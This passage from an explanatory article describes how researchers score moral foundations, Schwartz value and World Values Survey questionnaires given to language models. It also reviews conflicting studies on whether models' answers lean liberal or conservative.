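# Moral foundations, Schwartz value and World Values Survey questionnaires given to language models

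## What the three questionnaires measure and how answers are scored

Since about 2022, researchers have been testing large language models with questionnaires that psychologists and sociologists use to measure human values. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers most often use three questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) gives scores for five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, gives scores for basic values such as security, achievement and benevolence. The World Values Survey (WVS) is a repeated survey of national samples, and sociologists use ten of its questions to place each country on a two-dimensional "cultural map".

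These questionnaires appeal to researchers because hundreds of thousands of people have answered them. A researcher can compare a model's score with the average for American conservatives or for adults in Jordan, and see whose answers the model's answers resemble. It is harder to tell whether the scores reveal anything more, partly because psychologists designed the questionnaires for people and were arguing about what they measure well before anyone gave them to language models. Those arguments are about reliability and validity. A questionnaire is reliable if the same respondent gets the same score again, and valid if it measures what its makers say it measures.

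A base model is trained only to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Post-training is further training that turns a base model into a helpful and safe assistant, and the chatbots that most people use have all gone through it. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

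The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph searched lists of virtues from many cultures for widespread moral concerns with a plausible evolutionary origin. They settled on five, which they called foundations. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (2009), Graham, Haidt and Nosek sorted these into two groups: the individualizing foundations of care and fairness, which protect individuals, and the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity, which hold groups together.

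The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* of Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) has 30 scored items, each a question or statement. In the first half, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One care item is "Whether or not someone was cruel." In the second half, people rate how much they agree with a statement, again from 0 to 5. One authority item is "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." Each foundation has six items, three from each half. Two further items catch people who are not paying attention. In one, people rate how relevant being good at math is to right and wrong.

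On the self-scoring sheet, people add up their six ratings for each foundation, for a total between 0 and 30. Many researchers use the average instead. If a respondent rates the six care items 5, 5, 4, 5, 5 and 4, the total is 28 and the average is 28 ÷ 6 = 4.67. The sheet also lists average totals for politically moderate Americans, which are 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. The moderates' care total divided by six is 3.37, so this respondent scores 1.3 points higher. Anyone comparing two papers needs to check how each one numbers the answers. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*, a study of people, used a computer program that numbered them from 1 to 6, which adds one point to every average, so the same six care answers would average 5.67.

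The scores are informative because they are linked to politics. In the first of four studies, Graham and colleagues had 1,613 adults, most of them in the United States or Britain, rate 15 considerations for moral relevance. Liberals rated care and fairness as more relevant than conservatives did, and conservatives gave higher ratings to loyalty, authority and purity. Both groups cared a good deal about harm and unfairness, but they differed more sharply in how they weighted the foundations relative to one another. Strong conservatives weighted all five about equally, while liberals rated the two individualizing foundations (care and fairness) far above the three binding ones (loyalty, authority and purity). When researchers call a model's moral profile liberal, they mean that its ratings show this gap.

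The same contrast also appeared when 2,212 Americans judged concrete moral statements, and in the words that preachers used in liberal and conservative churches. In another study, 8,193 people said how much money they would need to do something objectionable, such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. After the researchers adjusted for religious attendance and other background variables, conservatives still asked for more money than liberals to violate the binding foundations. But they were also very slightly more reluctant to violate care and fairness, which contradicted the prediction. The evidence is therefore stronger for the difference on the binding foundations than for the difference on care and fairness.

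Graham and colleagues also cautioned that the relevance ratings, which make up half of the MFQ, are "self-theories about moral judgment". Even human respondents are reporting what they believe influences their moral judgments, which may differ from what actually does.

The main dispute among psychologists is whether the questionnaire measures five separate things. If it does, people's answers to the six purity items should rise and fall together, partly independently of their answers about authority. Researchers test this by fitting a statistical model with five underlying factors and checking how well it reproduces the correlations among the items. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, has a maximum of 1, and by convention a good model reaches .95. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reports that the questionnaire's own developers got only .824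 from an international sample of more than 34,000 people. Samples of Swedish and South Korean students scored about .68. Zakharin and Bates then built a model that did fit and replicated it in four more samples. It keeps care and fairness but replaces the three binding foundations with five, separating purity from sanctity and loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country.

Zakharin and Bates cite stronger criticisms, including work in which the items fell into two groups rather than five, and work suggesting that people's politics shape their answers on the MFQ rather than the reverse. A meta-analysis they cite found almost no correlation between the foundations and political orientation in Black samples. However, in *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) pooled five samples with 464,229 people and found that the fit improved greatly when they treated the relevance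 items and the agreement items as two different kinds of question. This suggests that some of the misfit comes from the questionnaire's format rather than from the theory.

Several of the theory's founders accepted enough of the criticism to write a new questionnaire. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) developed the 36-item MFQ-2 with data from 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality, which concerns equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match what each person put in, and a person can value both. The paper also reviews evidence that scores on the original MFQ are hard to compare across populations. Iranians and Americans, for example, respond to the items in different enough patterns that their raw scores aren't directly comparable. Comparing a model's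 scores with those of American liberals and conservatives is therefore more reliable than comparing them with those of the average Korean or Iranian.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz's questionnaire covers much more than morality, including the wish for pleasure, success and an exciting life. It measures values indirectly, by asking people to read a short description of somebody and say how much that person is like them. For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" is an item for hedonism. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the questionnaire does this because people who have never put their values into abstract words can still recognise them in someone else. The six possible answers range from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Four of them express at least a little likeness,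 because people in pretests used that end of the scale more.

The questionnaire exists in versions of 21, 40 and 57 items. The 21-item version is part of the European Social Survey and has two items for most values, so it is quick but rather noisy. Schwartz reports an average internal consistency (how closely items for the same value agree, with a maximum of 1) of .57 for the 21-item version, .64 for the 40-item version and .77 for the 57-item version, known as the PVQ-RR. The two shorter versions give scores for ten values. The PVQ-RR can also split these into 19 narrower values, with three items for each.

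Schwartz arranges the ten values in a ring called the value circle: universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. A person can pursue neighbouring values in the same action. For example, someone who seeks power usually advances their own success as well. Opposite values conflict, so people rarely dominate others while protecting everyone's welfare. Two contrasts summarise the ring: concern for others (universalism and benevolence) lies opposite concern for oneself (power and achievement), and openness to change lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition).

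Researchers can check this claim by computing how strongly each pair of values correlates across many respondents. They then use multidimensional scaling to place the values as points on a plane, with strongly correlated values close together. With human data, the points fall roughly in a circle, in the expected order. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-RR to six language models and used a dataset of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups as their human benchmark.

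The other regularity is that societies tend to rank values similarly. Individuals differ in their priorities, but Rozen and colleagues summarise many studies in which caring for those close to oneself ranks high across societies and dominance over others ranks low. The 2012 European Social Survey, with 54,673 respondents in 29 countries, illustrates this. Respondents rated how much they resembled each person described, on a scale where 6 means "very much like me". GESIS, a German social-science institute, reports averages of 4.97 for the person who wants everyone treated equally, 4.84 for the one who wants to help people nearby, and 3.10 for the one who wants to be rich.

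The ranking is a much easier test for a language model than the circle, because a single fixed set of answers is enough to reproduce it. The circle appears only in how answers vary together across respondents, so a researcher looking for it needs many different sets of answers from the same model.

To score the PVQ, a researcher first makes sure that higher numbers mean greater importance. The European Social Survey codes answers in the opposite direction, with 1 for "very much like me", so the researcher subtracts each rating from 7. The score for a value is then the average of the ratings on its items. For example, ratings of 6, 6 and 5 on the three items for one value give a score of 5.67.

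For most purposes, the researcher then centres the score by subtracting the respondent's average across all items in the questionnaire, because people use rating scales differently. If that overall average is 4.40, the centred score is 5.67 − 4.40 = +1.27, which means that the respondent rates this value well above their own average. A second respondent who also scores 5.67 on the value but has an overall average of 5.50 gets a centred score of only +0.17, which means that this value is barely more important to them than the others. GESIS recommends centring whenever researchers compare the priorities of individuals or groups, on the ground that the relative importance of conflicting values drives behaviour. A model that answered 6 to every portrait would get a centred score of zero on every value.

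Centring removes a person's overall average rating, and psychologists disagree about whether that average is worth keeping. The usual view is that it reflects only a habit of agreeing with things. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that it can also carry meaning, since someone who rates nearly all values highly may simply be more guided by values than someone who rates them all low. The choice can change results a great deal. In a meta-analysis they cite, the value of power correlated at −.57 with the personality trait of agreeableness in studies with centred scores, and at −.25 in studies with raw ones. Their analyses also showed that centring produces a neater value circle, partly because centred ratings must balance out around zero. A high score on one value therefore forces lower scores elsewhere, which pushes some pairs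 of values towards the negative correlations that Schwartz's theory predicts for opposites. Scaling uncentred ratings also recovers the circle, but anyone who reports that a model's answers form a circle should still say whether the scores were centred.

Scores may also not be comparable between countries. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that earlier researchers who analysed the 21-item version across Europe could distinguish only seven values, because some neighbouring values on the ring merged. Even for those seven, they did not find scalar invariance, the condition that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same ratings whichever country they live in. Without it, a difference between two national averages may reflect a difference in how people answer.

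### The World Values Survey and the cultural map

The WVS is a long interview about religion, politics, family, work and much else. Most research that applies it to language models relies on the cultural map of the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which requires only ten questions. The human data come from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the WVS with the similar European Values Study. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compares models' answers with 393,536 interviews conducted in 112 countries and territories between 2005 and 2022. The table shows the ten questions as Tao and colleagues put them to a series of GPT models.

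| Topic | What the respondent has to say | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | How happy they are, all things considered | Four points |
| Trust | Whether most people deserve trust or call for caution | Two options |
| Authority | Whether growing respect for authority would be welcome | Good, don't mind, bad |
| Petitions | Whether they have signed one | Have, might, never would |
| God | How important God is in their life | 1 to 10 |
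| Homosexuality | How justifiable it is | 1 to 10 |
| Abortion | How justifiable it is | 1 to 10 |
| National pride | How proud they are of their nationality | Four points |
| Aims for the country | The top two of four: order, more say for the people, stable prices, free speech | Two choices |
| Children | Which qualities children should learn, out of eleven that include independence, imagination, obedience and religious faith | Up to five choices |

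The map has two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), reflects how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how free individuals are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Tao and colleagues connect the self-expression end with tolerance of diversity, gender equality and environmental protection, and the survival end with economic and physical security. The map became famous because successive waves of the survey since the early 1980s have reproduced the same two dimensions, with countries in much the same positions relative to one another. Countries have also generally moved towards secular-rational and self-expression values as their populations have grown richer and better educated.

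Turning ten answers into a point on the map takes three steps. The researcher begins by converting choices into numbers and standardizing each of them: subtract the human average for that question and divide by the human standard deviation, so that the result says how unusual the answer is among people. The next step applies the weights from a principal component analysis of the human data. This is a method that looks for the few weighted combinations of questions that capture as much as possible of the variation in people's answers. Multiplying the ten standardized answers by the first set of weights and adding them up gives PC1, and the second set of weights gives PC2. The last step rescales both onto the map's customary units:

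horizontal position (survival to self-expression) = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

vertical position (traditional to secular-rational) = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

A respondent who gave exactly the average human answer to all ten questions would score zero on both components and land at (0.38, −0.01). Tao and colleagues placed each country by averaging its respondents' scores within each survey year and then averaging across years. They excluded five countries because at least one question had no valid answers there, which left 107. They placed each model by putting its answers through the same three steps, and measured its resemblance to a country as the straight-line distance between the two points.

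The averages, standard deviations and weights in this procedure all come from human respondents, and the model supplies only its ten answers. Even if those answers form a pattern found in no human population, the formula still returns a point that is nearest to some country. The point also leaves out much detail. In the analysis by Tao and colleagues, the two components account for 39% of the variation among individual people, so two respondents can share a position and disagree on several of the questions. A country's position averages over thousands of people, while a model's may rest on a handful of answers, and some questions allow only two or three responses. If a quarter of all people say that others deserve trust, a model that switches its answer to that question moves by 2.3 standard deviations on it, a jump that no country's average could make.

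The map, like the PVQ, is disputed over whether answers can be compared across countries. Its makers apply one set of weights to everybody, which assumes that saying yes to a petition or to greater respect for authority reflects the same values in Sweden as in Jordan. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* cites Inglehart's research among the work on national differences that makes this problem of invariance pressing. The best reply is that the map has put the same countries in the same places for four decades, which an arbitrary set of questions would be unlikely to do. That supports the map as a description of how countries differ, but gives less support to the World Values Survey's own reading of the drift towards the secular, self-expressive corner as an "emancipatory moral progression", which is a moral judgment.

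### Putting the questions to a model

A person filling in a questionnaire remembers their earlier answers, but researchers must decide whether a model sees its own. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the MFQ to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM one item at a time, repeating the full instructions before each item so that question order and previous answers could not affect the response. Each prompt listed the permitted ratings and included an example with a rating already filled in, which the researchers varied at random in case the model copied it. They repeated this 50 times for each item.

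Rozen and colleagues presented all 57 items of the PVQ-RR in a single prompt. They wanted to test whether a model's answers within one conversation fit together as one person's do, which requires the model to have its other answers in context. They repeated this 300 times for each type of prompt, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, using the male and female versions of the questionnaire equally often. Presenting the items together is closer to the human procedure than presenting them one at a time, but it measures each item less cleanly because an odd early answer can affect the later ones.

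Researchers must also decide whom the model should answer as. A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt assigns it no country, party or character, but researchers have prompted for it in different ways. Abdulhai and colleagues added nothing beyond the task instructions. Rozen and colleagues, in their basic prompt, asked the model to rate how much each person in the questionnaire "is like you", without specifying who "you" was. Tao and colleagues opened each question with "You are an average human being" or one of nine variants, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". A model that took this literally would estimate what people in general think, which could differ a good deal from its answer to a question about itself. Results that papers report as default values may therefore be answers to different questions.

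The alternative is a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Rozen and colleagues tried four kinds: a title and surname; an age, gender, occupation and hobby; a two- or three-sentence biography the model had written; and a single stated priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws". A country prompt gives only a nationality. Tao and colleagues asked the model to answer as an average human being born and living in a named country.

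Some items make little sense without a persona. When interviewers ask people about national pride, they fill in the nationality, as the documentation in *World Value Survey Data* shows with the example of the French. Tao and colleagues had no nationality to fill in for the default condition, so they asked the model how proud it was "to be your nationality". A model also has no national history and has never signed a petition. It will usually still produce a number, because researchers word the prompt to get one. Tao and colleagues kept adjusting the instructions for each question until the models reliably returned only a score or an option. This makes the data tidy but hides any qualifications or objections the models would otherwise have written, and small changes in such instructions can change the answers.

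### Reading the answer

A model can give different ratings to the same item because, before it writes a rating, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, including each digit. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.2 to the rating 3, 0.7 to the rating 4 and 0.1 to the rating 5. Researchers can turn these probabilities into a score in four ways.

Researchers can ask the same question many times and keep the most common answer, which here is 4. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with 50 repetitions before applying the scoring key. Setting the temperature to zero gives nearly the same result from asking once, so Tao and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts instead of repeating them.

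Averaging the repeated answers preserves more information. In the example, the average of 50 answers would usually fall within about 0.15 of 3.9. Rozen and colleagues scored each value in the PVQ this way, averaging over its three items and all the repetitions. Abdulhai and colleagues also used an average in a side experiment, in which a model chose among five sums to give to charity and they averaged its choices over 20 runs.

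A researcher who can see the probability a model assigns to each rating doesn't need to sample answers. The expected score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability: 0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.9. However, companies do not always disclose these probabilities. After post-training, a model may also put much of its probability on starting a sentence, such as "As an AI", instead of giving a digit. The researcher then has to decide whether to discard that portion and rescale the probabilities of the digits so they add up to 1. Rescaling scores a model that was likely to decline as if it had answered.

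When a model clearly favours one rating, the most common answer and the expected score differ little, as with 4 and 3.9. The difference can be much larger when the probability is split between distant ratings. If a model gives the rating 5 a probability of 0.55 and the rating 1 a probability of 0.45, the most common answer is 5, but the expected score is 3.2, a rating the model would never give. Swapping the two probabilities changes the most common answer from 5 to 1 but lowers the expected score only to 2.8. Papers that keep only the most common answer can therefore report large shifts in a model's values when the probabilities have changed slightly, or perfect consistency when the model was close to undecided. A temperature below 1 also makes repeated answers agree more than the underlying probabilities would suggest. At 0.7, for example, the probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 become roughly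 0.14, 0.81 and 0.05.

The remaining method is to ask the model to state a distribution in words, for example by giving the percentage of respondents who would choose each option. This suits questions about how opinions vary across a population. However, the model generates these percentages as text, and they may not match the probabilities behind its own ratings. A model might estimate that 70% of respondents would choose 4, yet answer 5 every time it rates the item itself.

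## Moral foundations scores and political leaning

Because liberals and conservatives answer the MFQ differently, researchers have used it to test whether language models lean left or right, with conflicting results. An early study found that GPT-3 answered most like conservatives. A 2025 comparison of 21 newer models found that most of them judged cruelty and unfairness more harshly than the average American, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly. The results conflict partly because the studies tested different models and partly because they measured resemblance in different ways.

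### GPT-3 and PaLM

Abdulhai and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie, DaVinci2 and DaVinci3) and one version of PaLM. They scored each foundation from 0 to 5, using the most common of 50 answers to each item. To compare a model with a group of people, they added up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores on the five foundations. The human groups were anonymous internet volunteers, American students and South Korean students, each divided by self-described politics.

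By default, DaVinci2 lay 1.23 from the anonymous conservatives and 4.03 from the anonymous liberals. The researchers then repeated the test with a short instruction, such as "You are politically liberal." These are the distances from the anonymous volunteers:

| Instruction to DaVinci2 | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Liberal | 2.53 | 1.92 | 2.64 |
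| Moderate | 3.37 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Conservative | 6.03 | 3.48 | 2.44 |

The other models showed the same pattern more weakly. Babbage came closest to American conservatives and Curie to Korean ones. PaLM was almost equally close to Korean conservatives (a distance of 0.90) and Korean moderates (0.93), and DaVinci3 came closest to Korean moderates. Abdulhai and colleagues suggested that the training data might have a slight conservative bias. But their distances are less precise than the decimals imply, because the people and the models were scored differently. The anonymous volunteers were the 1,613 people in the first study by Graham and colleagues, who only rated how relevant considerations were, while the models' scores also include their agreement with statements.

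The bottom right figure in the table is odd, since telling DaVinci2 to be conservative doubled its distance from real conservatives. This was largely because the model then gave too little weight to fairness. Abdulhai and colleagues suspected that it had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) found a similar caricature among people. In that study, 2,212 American volunteers filled in parts of the MFQ as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. If one averages the two halves of the questionnaire and measures distance as Abdulhai and colleagues did, the volunteers' imitation of liberals was 0.49 from the real liberals, but their imitation of conservatives was 2.84 from the real conservatives. The volunteers portrayed conservatives as less concerned with care and fairness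 than they really were, and more concerned with the other three foundations. Liberals outnumbered conservatives in the sample by more than two to one and were the least accurate, but conservatives exaggerated too.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether the default scores were stable by putting each of 50 random dialogue passages from BookCorpus, a collection of text from books, before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's scores for fairness and loyalty hardly changed, while those for care and authority varied more. PaLM's scores varied less than DaVinci2's. This is reasonable evidence that irrelevant text doesn't change the scores much, but weak evidence of a stable moral outlook, because a model that gave middling ratings to every item would also pass the test.

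### Judging wrongdoing

Most MFQ items concern general principles. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, instead describe short scenes of wrongdoing, each meant to breach a single foundation. Respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is from 0 to 4. In a care scene, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In a loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The set also includes scenes about liberty, such as a man telling his fiancée to switch to his political party, and some harmless breaches of social norms. The purity foundation is called sanctity in this set.

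Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 of these vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. He compared their ratings with those of the nationally representative American sample that Clifford and colleagues surveyed. On average, the models rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. The models still ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did.

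Kirgis also plotted the models and the human average on a two-dimensional summary of the ratings. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI lay nearest the human average, as did smaller and earlier models from every company. Almost every company's larger and more capable models lay further away, with more weight on care, fairness and liberty and less on loyalty and authority. The models differ in age, size and training at once, so the trend can't show which difference is responsible.

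For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, the scoring formula as Kirgis prints it computes an expected score from only the three most probable ratings, without dividing by their total probability. Suppose a model gives the rating 2 a probability of 0.5, the rating 3 a probability of 0.25 and the rating 1 a probability of 0.15. The formula gives 1.90, but dividing by the total probability of 0.9 gives 2.11. The error always makes wrongdoing look less serious, and it is largest when a model spreads its probability over many ratings. It could therefore exaggerate how low the loyalty ratings of OpenAI's models are. It cannot explain why models rated care breaches as worse than people did, and it doesn't affect the Anthropic and Google models, for which Kirgis averaged ten separate answers.

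In a smaller study, *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave 90 of the vignettes to six chatbots, five times each in different orders. The ranking was similar, with fairness breaches rated highest on average (2.86) and loyalty breaches lowest (1.50). Repeated ratings also agreed least on loyalty. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.05 for the loyalty vignettes and 0.60 for the sanctity vignettes. Both studies found low loyalty ratings, but for some models the rating of any single loyalty vignette is close to noise.

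### Newer models on the questionnaire

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, gave the moral foundations questionnaire to four newer models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and an uncensored version of Vicuna, an open model. They told the models to answer with only a number. They ran the questionnaire first with no role, then with an instruction to answer as someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, and then with 28 invented biographies, half typical of American liberals and half of American conservatives.

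When assigned no role, the four models together agreed more strongly than people did on every foundation. Their gaps across the foundations totaled 4.41 points from liberals and 3.49 from conservatives, so they were far from both groups but somewhat nearer the conservatives. The largest gaps from liberals were 1.70 points on purity and 1.30 on authority. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues concluded that the models had no consistent political lean, and they could not tell whether the high ratings came from a general tendency to agree or from the wording of their prompt.

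They also found that the models' default answers were much like the ones they gave when told to be conservative, differing significantly only on fairness. Telling the models to be liberal shifted authority and purity by about 1.6 points each. Their answers in the liberal role differed from those of real liberals by 0.82, compared with a difference of 3.15 between the conservative role and real conservatives. The human volunteers' imitations were about as lopsided, but the volunteers made conservatives care too little about harm, whereas the models in the conservative role rated every foundation too high, including care. The conservative biographies made this worse on authority and purity, where the models' ratings exceeded those of real conservatives by about 1.4 points each.

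Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, found a profile closer to the one Kirgis describes. They gave the Norwegian version of the MFQ to six open-weight models and compared the results with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Each foundation's total could range from 6 to 36. Google's small Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, about six points above the Norwegian averages of 26.7 and 27.0, and stayed close to the human averages on the other three foundations. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B also scored above the Norwegians on care and fairness, by a smaller margin, but its purity score of 26.7 was well above their average of 20.0. Although both models answered the same questionnaire in Norwegian, only Gemma 4 had a profile that would be called liberal.

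### Asking models to choose

Two further studies from 2026 replaced rating scales with forced choices and covered more capable models. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of vignettes to GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and asked which violation was worse. They used 12 sets of pairs, covering six levels of severity in two presentation orders each. When they averaged each model's choices over all the sets, every model except Llama 4 produced a coherent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had ranked the same violations worst and least bad.

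The tidy ranking came partly from the averaging. A coherent ranking must be transitive, so if harm is worse than impurity and impurity is worse than disloyalty, harm must be worse than disloyalty. Only 36 of the 60 individual sets passed a lenient test of transitivity. Swapping which vignette came first changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

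In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) described pairs of people by one act each, asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, which person was morally better, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Acts about authority had the highest average rating in eight of the ten models, and acts about sanctity had the lowest in all ten. These ratings can't support a claim that the models lean conservative, because the 229 acts included both good deeds and wrongs, and a high rating only means that the models judged the people who did those acts to be better. If the authority acts were milder or more admirable than the care acts, even a judge who cared nothing for authority would rate them higher.

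### Why the results point in opposite directions

The early result arises because conservatives weight the five foundations about equally, so anyone who gives similar ratings to everything will look like a conservative. The table below shows the size of this effect, using published averages from the stereotype study by Graham and colleagues. The first two rows average the relevance and agreement halves of the questionnaire for people who answered as themselves. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues compared their models with the same pool of volunteers, so the approximate model scores in the third row are the human averages plus the gaps they report. The last column is the average for care and fairness minus the average for the three binding foundations.

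| Respondents | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 3.77 | 3.77 | 2.23 | 2.42 | 1.98 | 1.56 |
| Conservatives | 3.21 | 3.08 | 2.52 | 3.23 | 3.03 | 0.22 |
| Four models, no role | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

A respondent who ignored the questions and answered 3 every time would be at a distance of 0.21 + 0.08 + 0.48 + 0.23 + 0.03 = 1.03 from the conservatives and 3.92 from the liberals. DaVinci2's distances from Abdulhai and colleagues' conservative and liberal volunteers were 1.23 and 4.03, so a respondent whose answers reflected no moral views would have looked slightly more conservative than GPT-3 did.

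DaVinci2 rated care and fairness highest and authority lowest, but with smaller differences than human liberals show. Summed distance also depends on how high the ratings are overall. A respondent who answers 2 every time is 4.20 from the liberals and 5.07 from the conservatives, and so is classed as liberal despite showing no preference among the foundations. The gap in the last column avoids this problem because adding a point to every rating leaves it unchanged. On that measure, the four models in the third row are still closer to the conservatives.

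Andersen and Dichas found that some models answered the MFQ without following the content of its items. They used the questionnaire's two attention checks, the item about being good at math and a statement that doing good is better than doing bad, and three of their six models failed. Those three gave flat or middling answers that looked nearly human on average, so a researcher who looked only at the five foundation averages could have mistaken them for the most human-like models in the study.

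Flat answering, where a model gives every scene the same middling rating, does not explain what Kirgis found. It would make a model harsher than people on the foundations people treat lightly, and more lenient on those they treat seriously. In his data, both people and models rated loyalty breaches as less serious than care breaches, and the models were more lenient than people on loyalty. The models' ratings therefore distinguish somewhat between the foundations, and the difference from the early results must have another cause.

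Post-training is an obvious possible cause, and the evidence for it is suggestive. Abdulhai and colleagues understood DaVinci3 to be a version that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Its distance from the anonymous conservatives was greater than DaVinci2's (2.77, up from 1.23), but its distance from the anonymous liberals was the same (4.03). Compared with the American students, it was closer to the liberals (3.87, down from 4.83) and further from the conservatives (2.90, up from 2.57). Its answers also varied less, and on five of the first ten questions they didn't vary at all. Post-training could also explain the drift that Kirgis found in more capable models and the way models cluster by company. However, he didn't test any model both before and after post-training, and he says that his data can't identify the cause. Qwen3-14B suggests that post-training doesn't always shift models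 in the same direction.

The choice of instrument probably matters at least as much. Kirgis and Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested models of about the same generation, including Claude 3.5 Haiku in both cases, but only the vignettes gave a liberal-looking pattern. On the questionnaire, a model can readily agree that children need to learn respect for authority, and just as readily agree with a statement about compassion. With a vignette, it has to judge a particular person, such as a girl who takes the family car after her curfew, and it can easily endorse respect for authority but still judge her leniently. Nunes and colleagues found in 2024 that models' scores on the two instruments did not match. The instrument doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because Gemma 4 showed the liberal-looking pattern on the questionnaire too.

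The studies also measured political leaning differently. Abdulhai and colleagues asked which political group a model was nearest to, while Kirgis asked whether it scored above or below the average American. A model that rates care slightly above the national average and loyalty slightly below it leans liberal by the second method, but may still be nearer to conservatives than to liberals by the first. Most likely, the conservative reading of GPT-3 was largely an artefact of flat answers, and many newer models do judge breaches of loyalty more leniently than people do, for reasons nobody has yet isolated.

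### Loyalty and honesty

Kirgis suggests that models may score low on loyalty because loyalty dilemmas often require a choice between loyalty and honesty, and companies directly train their models to be honest. If so, the low score would be a side effect of honesty training and have little to do with politics.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) provides some supporting evidence. In its experiments, models had to decide whether to report wrongdoing by people who were close to them to varying degrees. They chose to report more than 90% of the time, and called reporting the right thing to do about as often. They predicted that a human would report only about half the time, and their reasoning for those predictions gave more weight to loyalty. So these models expect loyalty to influence other people but give it little weight in their own decisions. But their reasoning for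 reporting appealed to fairness and authority, and a model could prefer those to loyalty without any special regard for honesty.

The honesty account fits other evidence less well. It doesn't explain why the models were also lenient on authority and sanctity. It also predicts low loyalty ratings on the MFQ, which has an item about standing by family members who have done something wrong. But the four models that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested rated loyalty higher than either liberals or conservatives did, although the models' general tendency to agree may have hidden an effect. Even the example of the employee who jokes about his company may not involve a conflict between honesty and loyalty, since honesty doesn't oblige him to bring the subject up with competitors.

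Answers to loyalty questions may depend more on which group is named than on loyalty itself. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* points out that one MFQ loyalty item concerns love of country, and that liberals might appear more loyal than conservatives if it concerned love of a labor union instead. A model's rating could likewise reflect its view of companies or nations. Researchers could test this by rewriting each loyalty vignette with different groups. They could also test whether honesty training is responsible by sorting the vignettes by whether loyalty requires concealing something. If it is, the gap between models and people should shrink or vanish in vignettes without concealment.

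### Whether the word "liberal" is justified

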